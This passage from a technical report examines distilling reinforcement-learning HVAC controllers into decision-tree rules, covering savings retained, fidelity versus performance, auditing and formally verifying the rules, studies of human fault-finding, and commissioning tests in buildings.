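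The rules kept 98% of the agent's saving on the fan but only 73% of its saving on the chiller. The water tree may explain the smaller chiller saving, since its average error was about 7% of its range, the largest percentage of the three trees. Violations rose from 0.6 to 4.1 °C but stayed below those of both standard sequences, so the rules did not save energy by letting the rooms get uncomfortable.

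The 86% is fragile, mainly because it depends on the baseline. Here, Guideline 36 used only 3% less energy than the 2006 sequences and had more violations, whereas the field projects that Deshpande and colleagues collected had a median saving of 18%. Hot weather explains part of the difference, because the guideline's temperature reset does little on a hot day. But the agent used 60% less fan energy than Guideline 36, even though the agent did not command the fan and Guideline 36 has a pressure reset designed to save fan energy. A gap that large suggests that the baseline could have been tuned better, and Razzano and colleagues don't describe tuning its trim-and-respond parameters. If a tuned baseline had used 1,000 kWh, the agent would have saved 62 kWh and the rules 33 kWh, so the rules would have kept 53% of the agent's saving.

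The test also used the same July to train the agent, fit the trees and score the rules, so it doesn't show how the rules perform in other weather. Van Puyvelde and colleagues kept the test days for their heat pump trees out of the training data. The Turin test also used perfect forecasts, and three of the seven water rules depend on them. If the supply air is below 13 °C, the core damper is no more than 68% open, and an afternoon forecast at 22.5 °C turns out to be 23.5 °C, the rules would set the water to 11 °C instead of the 12.5 °C they would choose with a correct forecast.

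Finally, the researchers fitted the trees once and did not collect the agent's commands for the situations the rules led to. As a result, the seventh water rule, which sets the warmest water, never applied. It came from situations the agent had been in, but the plant never reached those conditions under the rules. A few rounds of DAgger would have shown whether better rules were available for the conditions the plant did reach.

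### How much other rule sets kept

Researchers were extracting rules from optimized controllers before deep RL became popular. In *Learning Near-optimal Decision Rules for Energy Efficient Building Control*, Domahidi, Ullmann and colleagues fitted readable rules to simulations of model predictive control, a type of planner. They did this because building operators were used to simple rules they could tune on site.

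*Explainable RL and Rule Reduction for Better Building Control* (Cho and Park, 2021) distilled an RL agent into a tree with at most four levels of tests. The agent was for a South Korean office that has two chillers with ice storage and 18 geothermal heat pumps. *Multi-zone field study of rule extraction control* (Bursill, O'Brien and Beausoleil-Morrison, 2020) took place in a real building. According to Razzano and colleagues, the researchers ran predictive control in 27 rooms and fitted one tree for the cooling season and another for the heating season.

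| Study | Teacher's saving | Rules' saving | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razzano and colleagues, against Guideline 36 | 18% | 16% | 86% |
| Cho and Park | 31.9% | 29.1% | 91% |
| Bursill and colleagues, cooling | 42% | 27% | 64% |
| Bursill and colleagues, heating | 18% | 33% | 183% |

Cho and Park tested their rules on only three days in August, though neither the agent nor the tree had trained on those days. In a fuller 2022 article, which Razzano and colleagues cite, they put the difference in savings at 1.2%. The baseline was the existing control, which used no heat pump energy on the three August days, so any rule that used the heat pumps sensibly would have captured a good part of the agent's saving.

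The field results are harder to explain. In cooling, the rules lost more than a third of the gain, but in heating they saved nearly twice as much as the controller they imitated. Differences in weather, rooms or occupants could explain some of this. The predictive controller's model may also have been poor in winter, and the tree may have smoothed out some of its bad decisions. The results vary too much to treat 86% or 91% as typical.

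In simulation, rules extracted from predictive control have done better. In *Extracting interpretable building control rules from multi-objective model predictive control data sets*, Yu and Pavlak started from a database of solutions in which no goal could improve without another getting worse. Their best rule sets kept 95% to 97% of the energy savings and 89% to 92% of the cost savings, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Penn State uses machine learning to improve HVAC*. Razzano and colleagues cite a 2013 study of window control by May-Ostendorp, Henze and colleagues, in which a statistical imitation kept 70% to 90% of the savings.

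### Fidelity and performance

The widest gap between fidelity and performance comes from a simulated office in London with a large south-facing window. The window has smart glazing, which can change how much sunlight it lets through. In *Advanced Control Strategies For The Modulation of Solar Radiation In Buildings*, Piscitelli, Brandi and colleagues (2020) extracted rules for the glazing from a predictive controller with perfect forecasts. According to Razzano and colleagues, the rules gave the same command as the controller only 60% to 65% of the time over a year, yet performance differed by about 1%.

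A result that Bastani and colleagues prove explains how this can happen. If $J$ is the total reward over a run, the student's loss is

$$J_{teacher} - J_{student} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big)\right]$$

where $s_t$ are the situations the student reaches and $a_t$ are its commands. A term is zero whenever the student does what the teacher would have done. Fidelity counts how many commands differ, while performance depends on what each difference costs.

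Suppose a student departs from the teacher in ten of a day's 26 decisions, at 2 cents each. Its fidelity is 62%, and it loses 20 cents. Another student departs only once, at 3 p.m., and leaves the west zone too warm until evening. If that discomfort is worth €3, the second student loses fifteen times as much as the first, despite a fidelity of 96%. In buildings, many departures cost little because walls and furniture store heat, so a slightly wrong command for half an hour hardly changes the room temperature.

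Bastani and colleagues give an extreme case in which the student that copies the teacher more closely earns less. The teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off one step before the end to collect a reward of 30. A student that always walks left matches the teacher everywhere except at the turn, so it misses the reward and earns nothing. Another student always walks right, which disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but earns a reward of just under 30 at the other end.

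The terms in the sum can also be negative. A student may gain by departing from a poor command by the teacher, which is how rules can outperform their teacher, as they did in the 27 rooms in winter. Developers usually measure fidelity on the teacher's records, but the sum covers the situations that the student encounters.

A student with high fidelity may still use different information from the agent. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled an agent that changes how lines connect in a power grid. Their tree agreed with the agent in most situations, but it relied mainly on how the grid was connected at the time, while the agent relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were. They warn that such a tree may not carry over to a different grid layout. A tree for a building might likewise use the hour of the day in place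 of the sun on the west windows. It would match the agent all summer but make mistakes once a tenant fitted blinds.

A developer should therefore report energy use and comfort measured while the student controls the plant, rather than rely on the fidelity score alone.

### Memory

Some agents base their commands on what happened earlier. The agent in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a recurrent network to carry information from one step to the next, because its sensors do not show how much heat the building's structure is holding. Suppose a zone reads 24.2 °C at noon on Monday and again on Thursday. On Monday the concrete is still hot from a weekend without cooling, so the agent sets the water to 11 °C. On Thursday it sets 13 °C. A tree that receives only the current readings has the same input on both days, so a leaf that averages the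 commands sets 12 °C each time, which is too warm for Monday and too cold for Thursday.

Nkashama and colleagues address this by giving the student the past two hours of readings at 15-minute intervals. Their training penalizes abrupt changes in commands as well as differences from the teacher, and uses three rounds of dataset aggregation. The best student matched the teacher with a reported accuracy of 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for a student without history. They ran only the best student in their final tests, so the effect of history on energy and comfort is unknown.

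Those tests covered a simulated small office in three climates. With regular occupancy, predicted discomfort exceeded the usual limit 46% of the time in Phoenix, 45% in San Francisco and 72% in Edmonton. Edmonton also had the highest reported energy saving, 30%. The savings are difficult to interpret because the printed formula gives a positive result when the student uses more energy than the baseline.

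The students were all neural networks, so this method preserves memory without producing readable rules. Giving a tree the same history would require eight inputs per sensor, or 200 for the Turin agent's 25 observations. A more readable option is to add one or two summary inputs, such as the average zone temperature since midnight or the previous setpoint. The recurrent agent outputs a change to the thermostat setpoint instead of a new value, and a tree could do the same, much as trim-and-respond does.

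### Many inputs and outputs

The more sensors and commands a teacher has, the larger the tree that imitates it tends to be. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with nearly 4,900 leaves to reach 96% of the network's score. Limiting such a tree to a readable size can make it a poor imitation of the teacher, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree that imitates its teacher poorly also performs poorly.

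One remedy is to remove inputs before fitting the tree. Stieger analyzed an existing learned HVAC controller and found that carbon dioxide readings influenced its commands most, probably because they reveal how many people are present. Stieger then cut the number of sensors by more than 70%. The reduced model behaved much like the original, but Stieger had no access to the building or a simulator of it, so the comparison could not include energy use or comfort. Another remedy is to prune the tree. Ringer and Tokic measure the reward after every pruning step, so a developer can stop just before the loss of reward becomes unacceptable.

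Using a separate tree for each output, as in Turin, creates a further difficulty because the agent chooses its commands together. It might cool the air equally well with cold water and a nearly closed valve or with warmer water and a wide-open valve. If the water tree imitates the first combination and the valve tree the second, the plant gets cold water through a wide-open valve and overcools the air. This could happen even if each tree has a small average error, which is another reason to test the trees together in the simulator.

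### New conditions

Distilled rules are fixed, and their thresholds come from the conditions in the records. Razzano and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are specific to the building they studied. Their records contain no January, no public holiday and no broken sensor, but the trees still output a command in all of these conditions because every reading leads to some leaf.

Even within familiar conditions, a student can have faults that its teacher lacks. Bastani and colleagues distilled a tree with 16 leaves for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in trial games. A formal check then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree that sent such situations to a safer command, and the check found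 no further failures.

A developer can make the records cover more situations by running the teacher through more weather, timetables and equipment faults, provided the teacher can handle them. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* varies the simulated building during training so that the controller learns to handle different conditions, and relies on the network's memory to adapt to the building at hand. A small tree without memory cannot adapt in that way, so it may be better to distill a separate short rule set for each building and repeat the work when the building changes. Each repeat takes hours of computing once a calibrated simulator exists, plus an engineer's time to read the new rules.

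## Read and check the rules before installation

Once a developer has distilled an agent into rules, an engineer can look for faults in them before they control any equipment. The seven chilled-water rules that Razzano and colleagues extracted for the Turin office are short enough to audit by hand, and every possible set of readings leads to exactly one of them. Some of the rules raise questions, but others are easy to accept. Rule 1, for example, sets colder water when the core zone's damper is more than 68% open, which is a sensible response to a zone that needs a lot of cooling.

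### An audit of the seven Turin rules

Rules 3 and 4 set the water warmer when a hotter afternoon is forecast, whereas the conventional sequences set it colder. If the forecast for four hours ahead is above 23 °C, rule 3 sets the water to 12.5 °C. Otherwise, rule 4 sets it to 11 °C.

The forecast may be a proxy for the time of day. At 6 a.m. the forecast for 10 a.m. is often still below 23 °C, and cold water at that hour helps cool the building before people arrive. The agent had the hour as an input, but Razzano and colleagues do not list it among the trees' inputs, so the trees could reflect it only through other readings. Warmer water later in the day also makes sense because it makes the chiller more efficient, and the chiller did run more efficiently under the agent and the extracted rules than under either standard sequence. But neither explanation accounts for 11 °C water on a mild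 afternoon. The published rules and results are not enough to tell whether the pattern is a sound discovery or an accident of one July. An engineer could refit the tree with the hour as an input and see whether the forecast test disappears.

The simulation used perfect forecasts, which is a flaw in the test more than in the rules. A wrong forecast can move the water setpoint by at most 1.5 °C, because it can only switch the plant among rules 2, 3 and 4, whose setpoints are 11.5, 12.5 and 11 °C. A missing forecast is more serious, because no rule covers it. An engineer would have to add a fallback setpoint for when the weather service stops responding, such as 11 °C, the coldest of the three.

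Rules 5 to 7 apply when the supply air is at 13 °C or above, and the only room temperature they use is the east zone's. Suppose that at 3 p.m. the west zone is at 26 °C, the east zone is at 23.8 °C and the supply air is at 13.5 °C. Rule 6 sets the water to 13 °C, as it would if the west zone were comfortable. Razzano and colleagues take the east-zone test as a sign that the strategy can identify local temperature differences. But all five zones may have warmed and cooled together in the simulation, and the east zone's temperature may just have happened to separate the agent's commands slightly better than the others. Either way, depending on one zone's temperature is a defect in a real building, because a single sensor can fail. Using the highest of the five zone temperatures would be safer, though the developer would have to rerun the simulation with that change.

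The east sensor matters even more because the rules contain a feedback loop. They set the water temperature based on the supply air temperature, which itself depends largely on the water temperature, because air cannot leave a cooling coil colder than the water entering it. Suppose the supply air reaches 14.6 °C on a hot day while the east zone is at 23.9 °C. Rule 7 sets the water to 14 °C, so the coil can cool the air to 14 °C at best, and probably not quite that far. Half an hour later the supply air may still be above 14.5 °C, in which case rule 7 applies again. The loop ends when the east zone rises above 24 °C and rule 5 sets the water to 12 °C. If the east sensor is stuck at 23 °C, rule 5 never applies, and the other four zones keep receiving warm air.

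Nobody has seen this happen, because rule 7 never applied in the test of the extracted rules, but an untested rule that could keep itself in force is a defect. The simplest repair is to delete rule 7 and let rule 6 cover all supply air temperatures from 13 °C upward. This would not change the July results. Rule 6 has a milder version of the same loop, since 13 °C water cannot cool the supply air back below 13 °C.

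Rule 3, the most frequently used rule, sets 12.5 °C water and applies only when the supply air is below 13 °C. For it to apply twice in a row on a warm day, the coil has to cool the air to within half a degree of the water. The simulated coil apparently did this, but many real coils would need much colder water to produce the same air. With such a coil, the supply air would rise above 13 °C, and the plant would mostly run under rules 5 to 7, which the simulation used much less. Engineers cannot tell whether this is a defect without the data sheet for the installed coil.

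The rules, the agent's observations and its reward all omit humidity. A coil dries air only where its surface is colder than the air's dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense. For air at 24 °C and 50% relative humidity, the dew point is about 13 °C, so a coil supplied with water at 13 or 14 °C would remove no moisture.

The supply air temperature does limit how much moisture the supply air can bring into the rooms. Air at 13 °C can hold only as much moisture as air at 24 °C and 50% humidity contains, so rules 1 to 4 start from fairly dry supply air. The limit rises to 55% with supply air at 14.5 °C, and to 69% at 18 °C, the warmest the reward allows without a penalty. People in the rooms then add more moisture.

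Removing moisture takes energy, so some of the saving could come from leaving it in the air, much as unbilled boiler heat could lower a controller's score in the Smart Buildings Challenge. Razzano and colleagues compared the controllers on electricity use and zone temperatures, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. The simulation would need to record humidity, and a plant in a humid climate would need a rule that lowers the water temperature when the rooms get damp.

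### Three rule sets at once

One water rule, one of the six economizer rules and one of the nine valve rules apply at any time, so there are up to

$$7 \times 6 \times 9 = 378$$

combinations. Some cannot occur because their conditions contradict each other, and a computer can list the ones that can. The simulated July contained at most about 600 half-hourly decisions, so even if the plant had visited all 378 combinations equally often, it would have tried each one less than twice. A person can review 22 rules one at a time but would struggle to review every combination.

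### Checking every leaf by computer

An and colleagues developed a way to check a decision tree that is too large to read. Their trees choose heating and cooling setpoints every 15 minutes from six readings: zone temperature, outdoor temperature, outdoor humidity, wind speed, solar radiation and the number of people present.

The teacher was a planner that searched for good setpoints partly at random, so it could choose different setpoints in identical conditions. At one time step, it had more than a 10% chance each of choosing heating setpoints of 15 °C and 22 °C. An and colleagues ran the planner repeatedly for each situation and kept its most frequent choice. They then fitted a decision tree to those choices. The tree always gives the same setpoint for the same readings.

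They require a tree to meet three criteria. In winter, the comfort range is 20 to 23.5 °C.

1. If the zone is comfortable, the probability that it stays comfortable must exceed a threshold chosen by the building manager.
2. If the zone is too warm, the setpoint must be below the zone temperature.
3. If the zone is too cold, the setpoint must be above the zone temperature.

Criteria 2 and 3 require only that the system push the temperature in the right direction. The right amount of heating or cooling depends on how fast the room is changing, so An and colleagues leave the amount to the policy.

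To check these two criteria, a program works out which readings lead to each leaf. It starts with all possible readings and follows the path from the root, narrowing the range at every test. The readings that remain form the leaf's input box. The box for Rule 6 in Turin, for example, covers supply air from 13 °C to just under 14.5 °C, an east zone at 24 °C or below, and any value for every other reading.

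The program then compares the box with the leaf's command. Suppose a leaf covers all zone temperatures below 19 °C and has a setpoint of 17 °C. A room at 18 °C would get no heat, so the leaf fails criterion 3. The program replaces the setpoint with the middle of the comfort range, 21.75 °C in winter. That value always satisfies both criteria, but An and colleagues acknowledge that this repair ignores the risk of overshooting.

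The researchers tested the method on a simulated five-zone building of 463 square metres during January in two cities. The table compares the savings with those of CLUE, an earlier learned controller from some of the same researchers. Both are measured against the building's default controller.

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the tree | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected under criterion 2 | 0 | 0 |
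| Leaves corrected under criterion 3 | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated probability of staying comfortable | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Monthly saving with CLUE | 129.6 kWh | 32.5 kWh |
| Monthly saving with the tree | 149.6 kWh | 71.8 kWh |
| Increase in the saving | 15% | 121% |

The 88 corrected leaves are the best argument for this kind of check. They made up about 5% of the 1,646 leaves in the Tucson tree, and each could have left a cold room without heat. A person reading the whole tree could easily have missed them.

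An and colleagues' headline result, that their method saves 68.4% more energy than CLUE, is less impressive than it sounds. The figure is, apart from rounding, the average of the percentage increases in the two cities, and the Tucson increase is so high mainly because CLUE saved very little there. Across the two cities combined, their method saved 37% more than CLUE. The extra saving was 20 kWh a month in Pittsburgh and 39 kWh in Tucson, which would be worth about €5 and €10 at an assumed price of €0.25 per kWh.

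The trees probably did not need to be so large. When An and colleagues varied the number of recorded decisions, control performance leveled off within 100 records in both cities, while the trees kept growing with more data. A tree fitted to 100 records cannot have more than 100 leaves. Most of the Tucson tree's 1,646 leaves therefore seem to have added work for an auditor without improving comfort or energy use much.

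### Gaps in the leaf check

An and colleagues describe criteria 2 and 3 as giving a 100% guarantee, but their printed algorithm does not support this for every leaf, because it checks a leaf only if its whole box lies outside the comfort range. For example, it skips a leaf that covers zone temperatures from 19 to 21 °C, which straddles the lower comfort limit. If that leaf has a setpoint of 19 °C, a room at 19.5 °C is too cold but gets no heat. The program could fix this by splitting every straddling leaf at the comfort limit and checking the part outside the comfort range.

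Criterion 1 is harder to check because it depends on how the building responds. The program draws a comfortable situation from historical data and adds a little random variation. It then looks up the tree's command and uses a learned model of the building to predict the zone temperature 15 minutes later. The probabilities in the table are the shares of predictions that stay within the comfort range.

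An and colleagues offer a proof that checking one step ahead gives the same result as checking any number of steps ahead, but this doesn't hold in general. Suppose a tree lets a room cool from 20.6 °C to 20.3 °C, then to 20.1 °C and finally to 19.9 °C, which is below the comfortable range. A one-step check would count only 20.1 °C as a failure and the two higher temperatures as safe. A three-step check would count all three as failures, because each leads to discomfort within three steps.

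The 94.6% for Pittsburgh therefore applies only to the next 15 minutes. If each step had an independent 5.4% risk of discomfort, a room would have only a 17% chance of staying comfortable for eight hours. The real chance is probably higher, because failures tend to cluster in difficult weather, but the one-step figure isn't enough to calculate it. The check also uses the same learned model that helped produce the tree. If the model overestimates how well the building holds heat, the tree may heat too little and still pass the check.

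### Checking the tree and the building together

A stronger method follows the tree's commands and the building's response over many steps. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that does this for a range of starting conditions at once.

Suppose the range for the Turin office has supply air between 12.8 and 13.2 °C, the core damper at 55%, the east zone at 23.5 °C and a hot afternoon ahead. The supply air range straddles the 13 °C threshold, so the algorithm splits the range in two. Rule 3 sets the water to 12.5 °C for the colder part, and rule 6 sets it to 13 °C for the warmer part. For each part, the algorithm then calculates a region that contains every state the plant could reach during the next half hour, and sends that region through the tree again. If no region includes a forbidden state, such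 as a zone above 26 °C, the tree is safe from every starting point in the range for the period covered.

The regions cover the moments between decisions. A zone could overheat at 2:15 p.m. and recover by 2:30, and a check of only the half-hourly decisions would miss it. A closed-loop check could also show whether rule 7 can leave the plant stuck with warm water.

To use the method, an engineer has to supply:

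- differential equations for how the plant changes under each command;
- the full range of starting conditions;
- the time between decisions;
- the states to avoid and any goal the plant must reach.

The equations are the main obstacle to verifying a controller for a building. The largest system that Schilling and colleagues verified was a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, controlled by a tree with 177 nodes. An office with five zones, a coil, ducts and a chiller has more variables. The method also assumes that the equations stay the same over time, but the weather changes how a building behaves through the day. An engineer could add the hour as another variable and use simplified equations, perhaps one per zone as in Shieh and Fu's controller. The proof would then apply only to the simplified building under the assumed weather.

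Splitting can also make the calculation enormous, because in the worst case each region splits into one part for every leaf at every decision. For a tree with seven leaves and 26 decisions a day, that is $7^{26}$, or about $10^{22}$ parts. In practice, most regions cross few thresholds, and the quadrotor check took less than seven minutes on a laptop. Schilling and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can settle the question for every tree and plant if the period being checked has no end, though it can be settled for some systems. When they checked a small tree that balances a pole on a cart, the calculation eventually stopped producing new states, which proved that the tree would keep the pole balanced forever.

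Engineers can verify neural networks this way too. Another team had already verified the network that the quadrotor tree imitates, but had to divide the starting conditions into 16 parts, each taking 10 to 59 minutes. The tree was faster to verify, but an owner who wants only a proof of safety does not necessarily need readable rules.

### Whether people find faults in rules they can read

A computer can check only the requirements that someone has given it. The three criteria for the Pittsburgh and Tucson trees would not reveal a damp room or a policy that depends on one sensor. The audit therefore also needs people who can think of such problems, but the experiments so far suggest that people often miss faults in models they can read.

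Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula, which used two inputs for some groups and eight for others. Half the groups could see how the formula worked, while the rest saw only its predictions. The predictions for the test apartments were nearly always the same in every group, so differences in behavior came from how the researchers presented the formula.

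Participants who could see the two-input formula were the best at predicting its output, the first of the four abilities that define an auditable policy, but they were no better at using it. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not.

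Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible details distracted people from noticing that the apartment was odd. In one experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. In another, participants estimated every price before seeing the formula. Those who then saw how the formula worked corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the earlier experiments.

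Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, set a task closer to auditing a controller than judging a price is. They showed 62 people a simple capture-the-flag game and a set of rules for the moves a team could make. Participants had to decide whether every plan the rules allowed would win. They saw the rules as logical formulas, as English text or as decision trees.

Participants answered correctly 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. They preferred the English text, but neither text nor trees produced significantly better answers than formulas. They also tended to approve, and were wrong more often than right when the rules allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan instead of checking all the others. The 13 participants who knew formal logic well did somewhat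 better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

The Turin rules are easier to check in one way, because they give a single command for each set of readings, whereas the game's rules allowed many different plans. But an auditor still has to work out whether any situation could lead to a bad result, and the participants did worst at this.

Practice may not solve the problem. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants work out example moves that satisfied the rules before judging the rules. Some of these participants also received feedback on their examples. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between these groups and a group that judged the rules without working out examples. This was higher than in the earlier study, but the game was different, so the increase does not show that people had improved.

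Newer work has mostly tested whether people can follow a decision tree. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants answered four questions about which action a tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. The inputs were numbers from a neural network with labels such as "Feature 12", so participants could trace a decision but couldn't judge whether it was sensible. They also saw only a shortened tree, with three levels of tests, while the reported scores came from the full tree. An HVAC auditor should confirm that the printed rules are all the rules the controller will run.

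In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) note that user studies are expensive, so they measure computing time and memory use instead. Ringer and Tokic call for controlled studies of whether pruning a tree helps people understand it. A fast or small policy may well be easier to read, but speed and size don't measure how many faults a reader will find.

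None of these experiments involved building engineers reviewing rules for equipment they know. Building engineers have seen stuck dampers and failed sensors, so they may notice risks that a member of the public would miss. Until someone tests whether they do, an owner should treat an engineer's approval as weak evidence that the rules are safe, and rely on computer checks for any requirement the engineer can state exactly.

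The experiments also suggest ways to improve the review. Before seeing the rules, the engineer can write down the appropriate command for a dozen situations, including unusual ones such as a cold room on a warm day or a missing forecast. Any disagreement with the rules then needs an explanation. The owner can ask the engineer to find the situation the rules handle worst, instead of asking whether the rules look right. The developer can test how thorough the review is by planting a few errors in a copy of the rules, such as swapped 11 °C and 14 °C setpoints, and counting how many the engineer finds.

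## Commission the policy in the building

An engineer who has audited a set of rules knows what they should do, but a contractor still has to install them in a building where a sensor may read a degree too high and a valve may stick. Commissioning tests whether the installed system does what the rules require. The steps are the same for a standard sequence, a distilled rule set and a neural network, but the tests a commissioning agent can write for each are very different.

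### From point checks to the seasonal retest

In the five-zone office, the commissioning agent would start by checking points, which are single readings or commands in the BAS, such as the west zone's temperature. The agent would compare each sensor with a handheld instrument and command each damper and valve to several positions while a technician watches it move. These checks also reveal crossed labels, such as an "east zone" reading that comes from the west. In *Commissioning ASHRAE High-Performance Sequences of Operation*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Milesi Ferretti, Galler and colleagues (2019) compared the airflow reading at an air handler with the sum of the readings from its six VAV boxes and found that they agreed to within 1%.

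Next, a technician tunes each feedback loop so that it settles at its setpoint without oscillating. To check a supply air loop, Milesi Ferretti and colleagues raised the setpoint in three steps of 2.8 °C, 20 minutes apart, then lowered it three times. At the end of each 20 minutes, the air was within 0.4 °C of its setpoint.

Functional tests come after this, because they are hard to interpret if the sensors and loops don't work. The agent then reviews trends, readings the BAS records over days, to find problems that a short test would miss, such as a damper that never stops moving. At handover, the operators receive the sequence, the final parameters, the test results and training.

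The last step is a retest in another season. According to the California Energy Commission's *Acceptance Test Requirements*, acceptance tests in California take place before a building receives its certificate of occupancy. A building that opens in July has therefore passed its tests before going through a winter or a normal working day.

### A functional test for trim-and-respond

One example is the duct pressure reset, with a trim of −12 Pa every two minutes, a response of +15 Pa for each request beyond the first two, and a cap of +32 Pa on the response. The agent waits until the fan has run past its ten-minute delay, starts from a setpoint of 120 Pa, and forces the VAV boxes to send a chosen number of requests at each time step.

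| Requests | Expected change | Expected setpoint | Error this step would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 Pa | 108 Pa | Wrong trim amount |
| 2 | −12 Pa | 96 Pa | Too few ignored requests |
| 3 | −12 + 15 = +3 Pa | 99 Pa | Wrong response per request |
| 4 | −12 + 30 = +18 Pa | 117 Pa | Response that doesn't grow with the number of requests |
| 6 | −12 + 32 = +20 Pa | 137 Pa | Missing cap |
| 0 | −12 Pa | 125 Pa | Setpoint that stays high after the requests stop |

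The controller passes if every setpoint is within 1 Pa of the expected value.

Milesi Ferretti and colleagues ran a similar test on real controllers connected to a simulated office. They raised the airflow setpoints in two zones until the boxes sent five requests, then six. Given that controller's parameters, the pressure setpoint should have risen by about 20 Pa at each step. It rose by about 15.5 Pa, and after the requests stopped, it fell by the same amount instead of by 12.4 Pa.

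This problem would have been easy to miss. The test script listed an expected rise of 15 Pa, which is the response to a single extra request, so an agent who relied on the script would probably have accepted the result. The controller's parameters were also correct, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. Milesi Ferretti and colleagues suspect that a fixed value in the program was overriding them. Rounding is another possible cause, because every recorded setpoint is a multiple of one-sixteenth of an inch of water (15.6 Pa), and a controller that calculated correctly but rounded to that step would have produced the same readings. Someone would have to read the program to find out which.

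Their first attempts at testing had failed for a different reason. The program read its inputs from internal variables that the test software could not overwrite, so the team had to change the program before testing it. An operator trying to override a faulty sensor would have had the same problem. An owner can prevent this by requiring that technicians be able to overwrite every input to any policy.

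### The same test for seven rules

The chilled-water rules for the Turin office have six thresholds, and an agent can test all of them by changing one reading at a time. The starting readings are supply air at 12.9 °C, the core damper at 69%, forecasts of 19.1 °C in two hours and 23.1 °C in four, and the east zone at 23.9 °C.

| Change to the readings | Rule that should apply | Expected water setpoint |
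|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11.0 °C |
| Core damper to 67% | 3 | 12.5 °C |
| Four-hour forecast to 22.9 °C | 4 | 11.0 °C |
| Two-hour forecast to 18.9 °C | 2 | 11.5 °C |
| Supply air to 13.1 °C | 6 | 13.0 °C |
| Supply air to 14.4 °C | 6 | 13.0 °C |
| Supply air to 14.6 °C | 7 | 14.0 °C |
| East zone to 24.1 °C | 5 | 12.0 °C |

The policy passes if every command is within 0.1 °C of the expected value. The test would reveal swapped forecasts, a damper threshold typed as 86% instead of 68%, or a sensor reporting in Fahrenheit. The test takes four hours at one decision every half hour, or less if the technician can trigger decisions by hand. The agent then removes the overrides and checks that the chiller delivers water at the commanded temperature.

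Eight steps are enough because the command stays the same between thresholds. The economizer and valve rules would need similar tests, and the agent should watch all three rule sets run together.

### The same test for a neural network

The network that those rules imitate has 25 inputs and no written thresholds. If each input took only two values, there would be $2^{25}$ combinations, or about 34 million. A laptop could calculate the network's command for all of them in minutes, but nobody has a list of the correct commands to check the results against.

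The agent can get expected values by running the developer's copy of the network on the same readings. If the copy sets the water to 12.3 °C and the installed network sets 13.1 °C, something went wrong during installation. The test is useful because a contractor can easily connect 25 inputs in the wrong order. But if the network has learned to send warm water on humid days, both copies will do so and the test will pass.

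Another option is to test outcomes, for example by requiring every zone to stay between 23 and 25 °C for 95% of occupied hours over two weeks. This test covers only the weather of those two weeks, and it gives little help in explaining why a zone failed. With the rules, the agent can check whether the command followed them and, if it did, whether the rule was bad or the plant failed to carry out the command. With the network, the agent can rule out an installation error but can't easily tell a bad decision from a stuck damper.

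The agent can also write requirements that any reasonable policy should meet. For example, the policy must never provide less cooling when the west zone is warmer and all other readings are the same. A computer can check this over millions of readings. These requirements are the closest thing a network has to a written sequence, but someone has to think of each one.

### Readable logic, badly installed

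A written expectation is of little use if nobody enforces it. Weather-adjusted electricity use rose by 2.8% in the small Minnesota library, which has one air handler and seven VAV boxes. The contractor programmed most of Guideline 36 but never enabled or properly tuned optimal start and stop or any of the setback and warmup modes. Zhou reports that the owner hired the controls contractor directly, without a mechanical engineer, so the contractor had to do both the design and the installation.

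The equipment was also unsuitable because the zones had too little reheat capacity. In winter, the operators therefore kept the supply air as warm as 32 °C, which defeats the purpose of the guideline's temperature reset. The reset worked in the cooling season but failed in the heating season, so testing only in summer would not have revealed the failure. The project's independent commissioning agent found that testing Guideline 36 took more time, and more skill in analyzing trends, than is usual in Minnesota.

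At the larger library, the consultant who replaced Guideline 36 with simpler sequences was also the commissioning agent. Neither the design nor the commissioning followed the guideline, and nobody independent could object. The operators in the study liked the guideline's aims but lacked the training to troubleshoot it without the risk of accidentally disabling an energy-saving feature. The owners asked for documentation written for building staff instead of controls engineers. Two libraries are too few to show how common these failures are, but at both, the standard didn't work as intended even though people could have read its rules.

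The effect of a rule can depend heavily on the building's sensors and control loops. In a simulation from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Huang and colleagues applied the same supply air temperature reset to a model of the laboratory's research building in six cases. The zone temperature sensors were accurate, read 1 °C too high or read 1 °C too low, and the loops controlling the VAV boxes were either ideal or poor. The reset chose nearly the same setpoints in every case, but annual energy savings ranged from 14% to 36%, and the effect on peak power ranged from a 25% reduction to a 75% increase.

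The largest savings came with sensors that read too high. These readings made the controller overcool the rooms, which reduced the energy used for reheating. An owner looking only at the energy bill would have seen an improvement, but a point check with a thermometer would have revealed the fault. Poor control loops made electricity demand swing and doubled the peak on one July day. Huang and colleagues treat the peak figures as rough because their model's one-minute steps can exaggerate such swings. They also studied only one unoccupied building in one climate. But a learned policy that chooses setpoints depends on the same sensors and loops, so it would face the same problems.

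### What commissioning costs and saves

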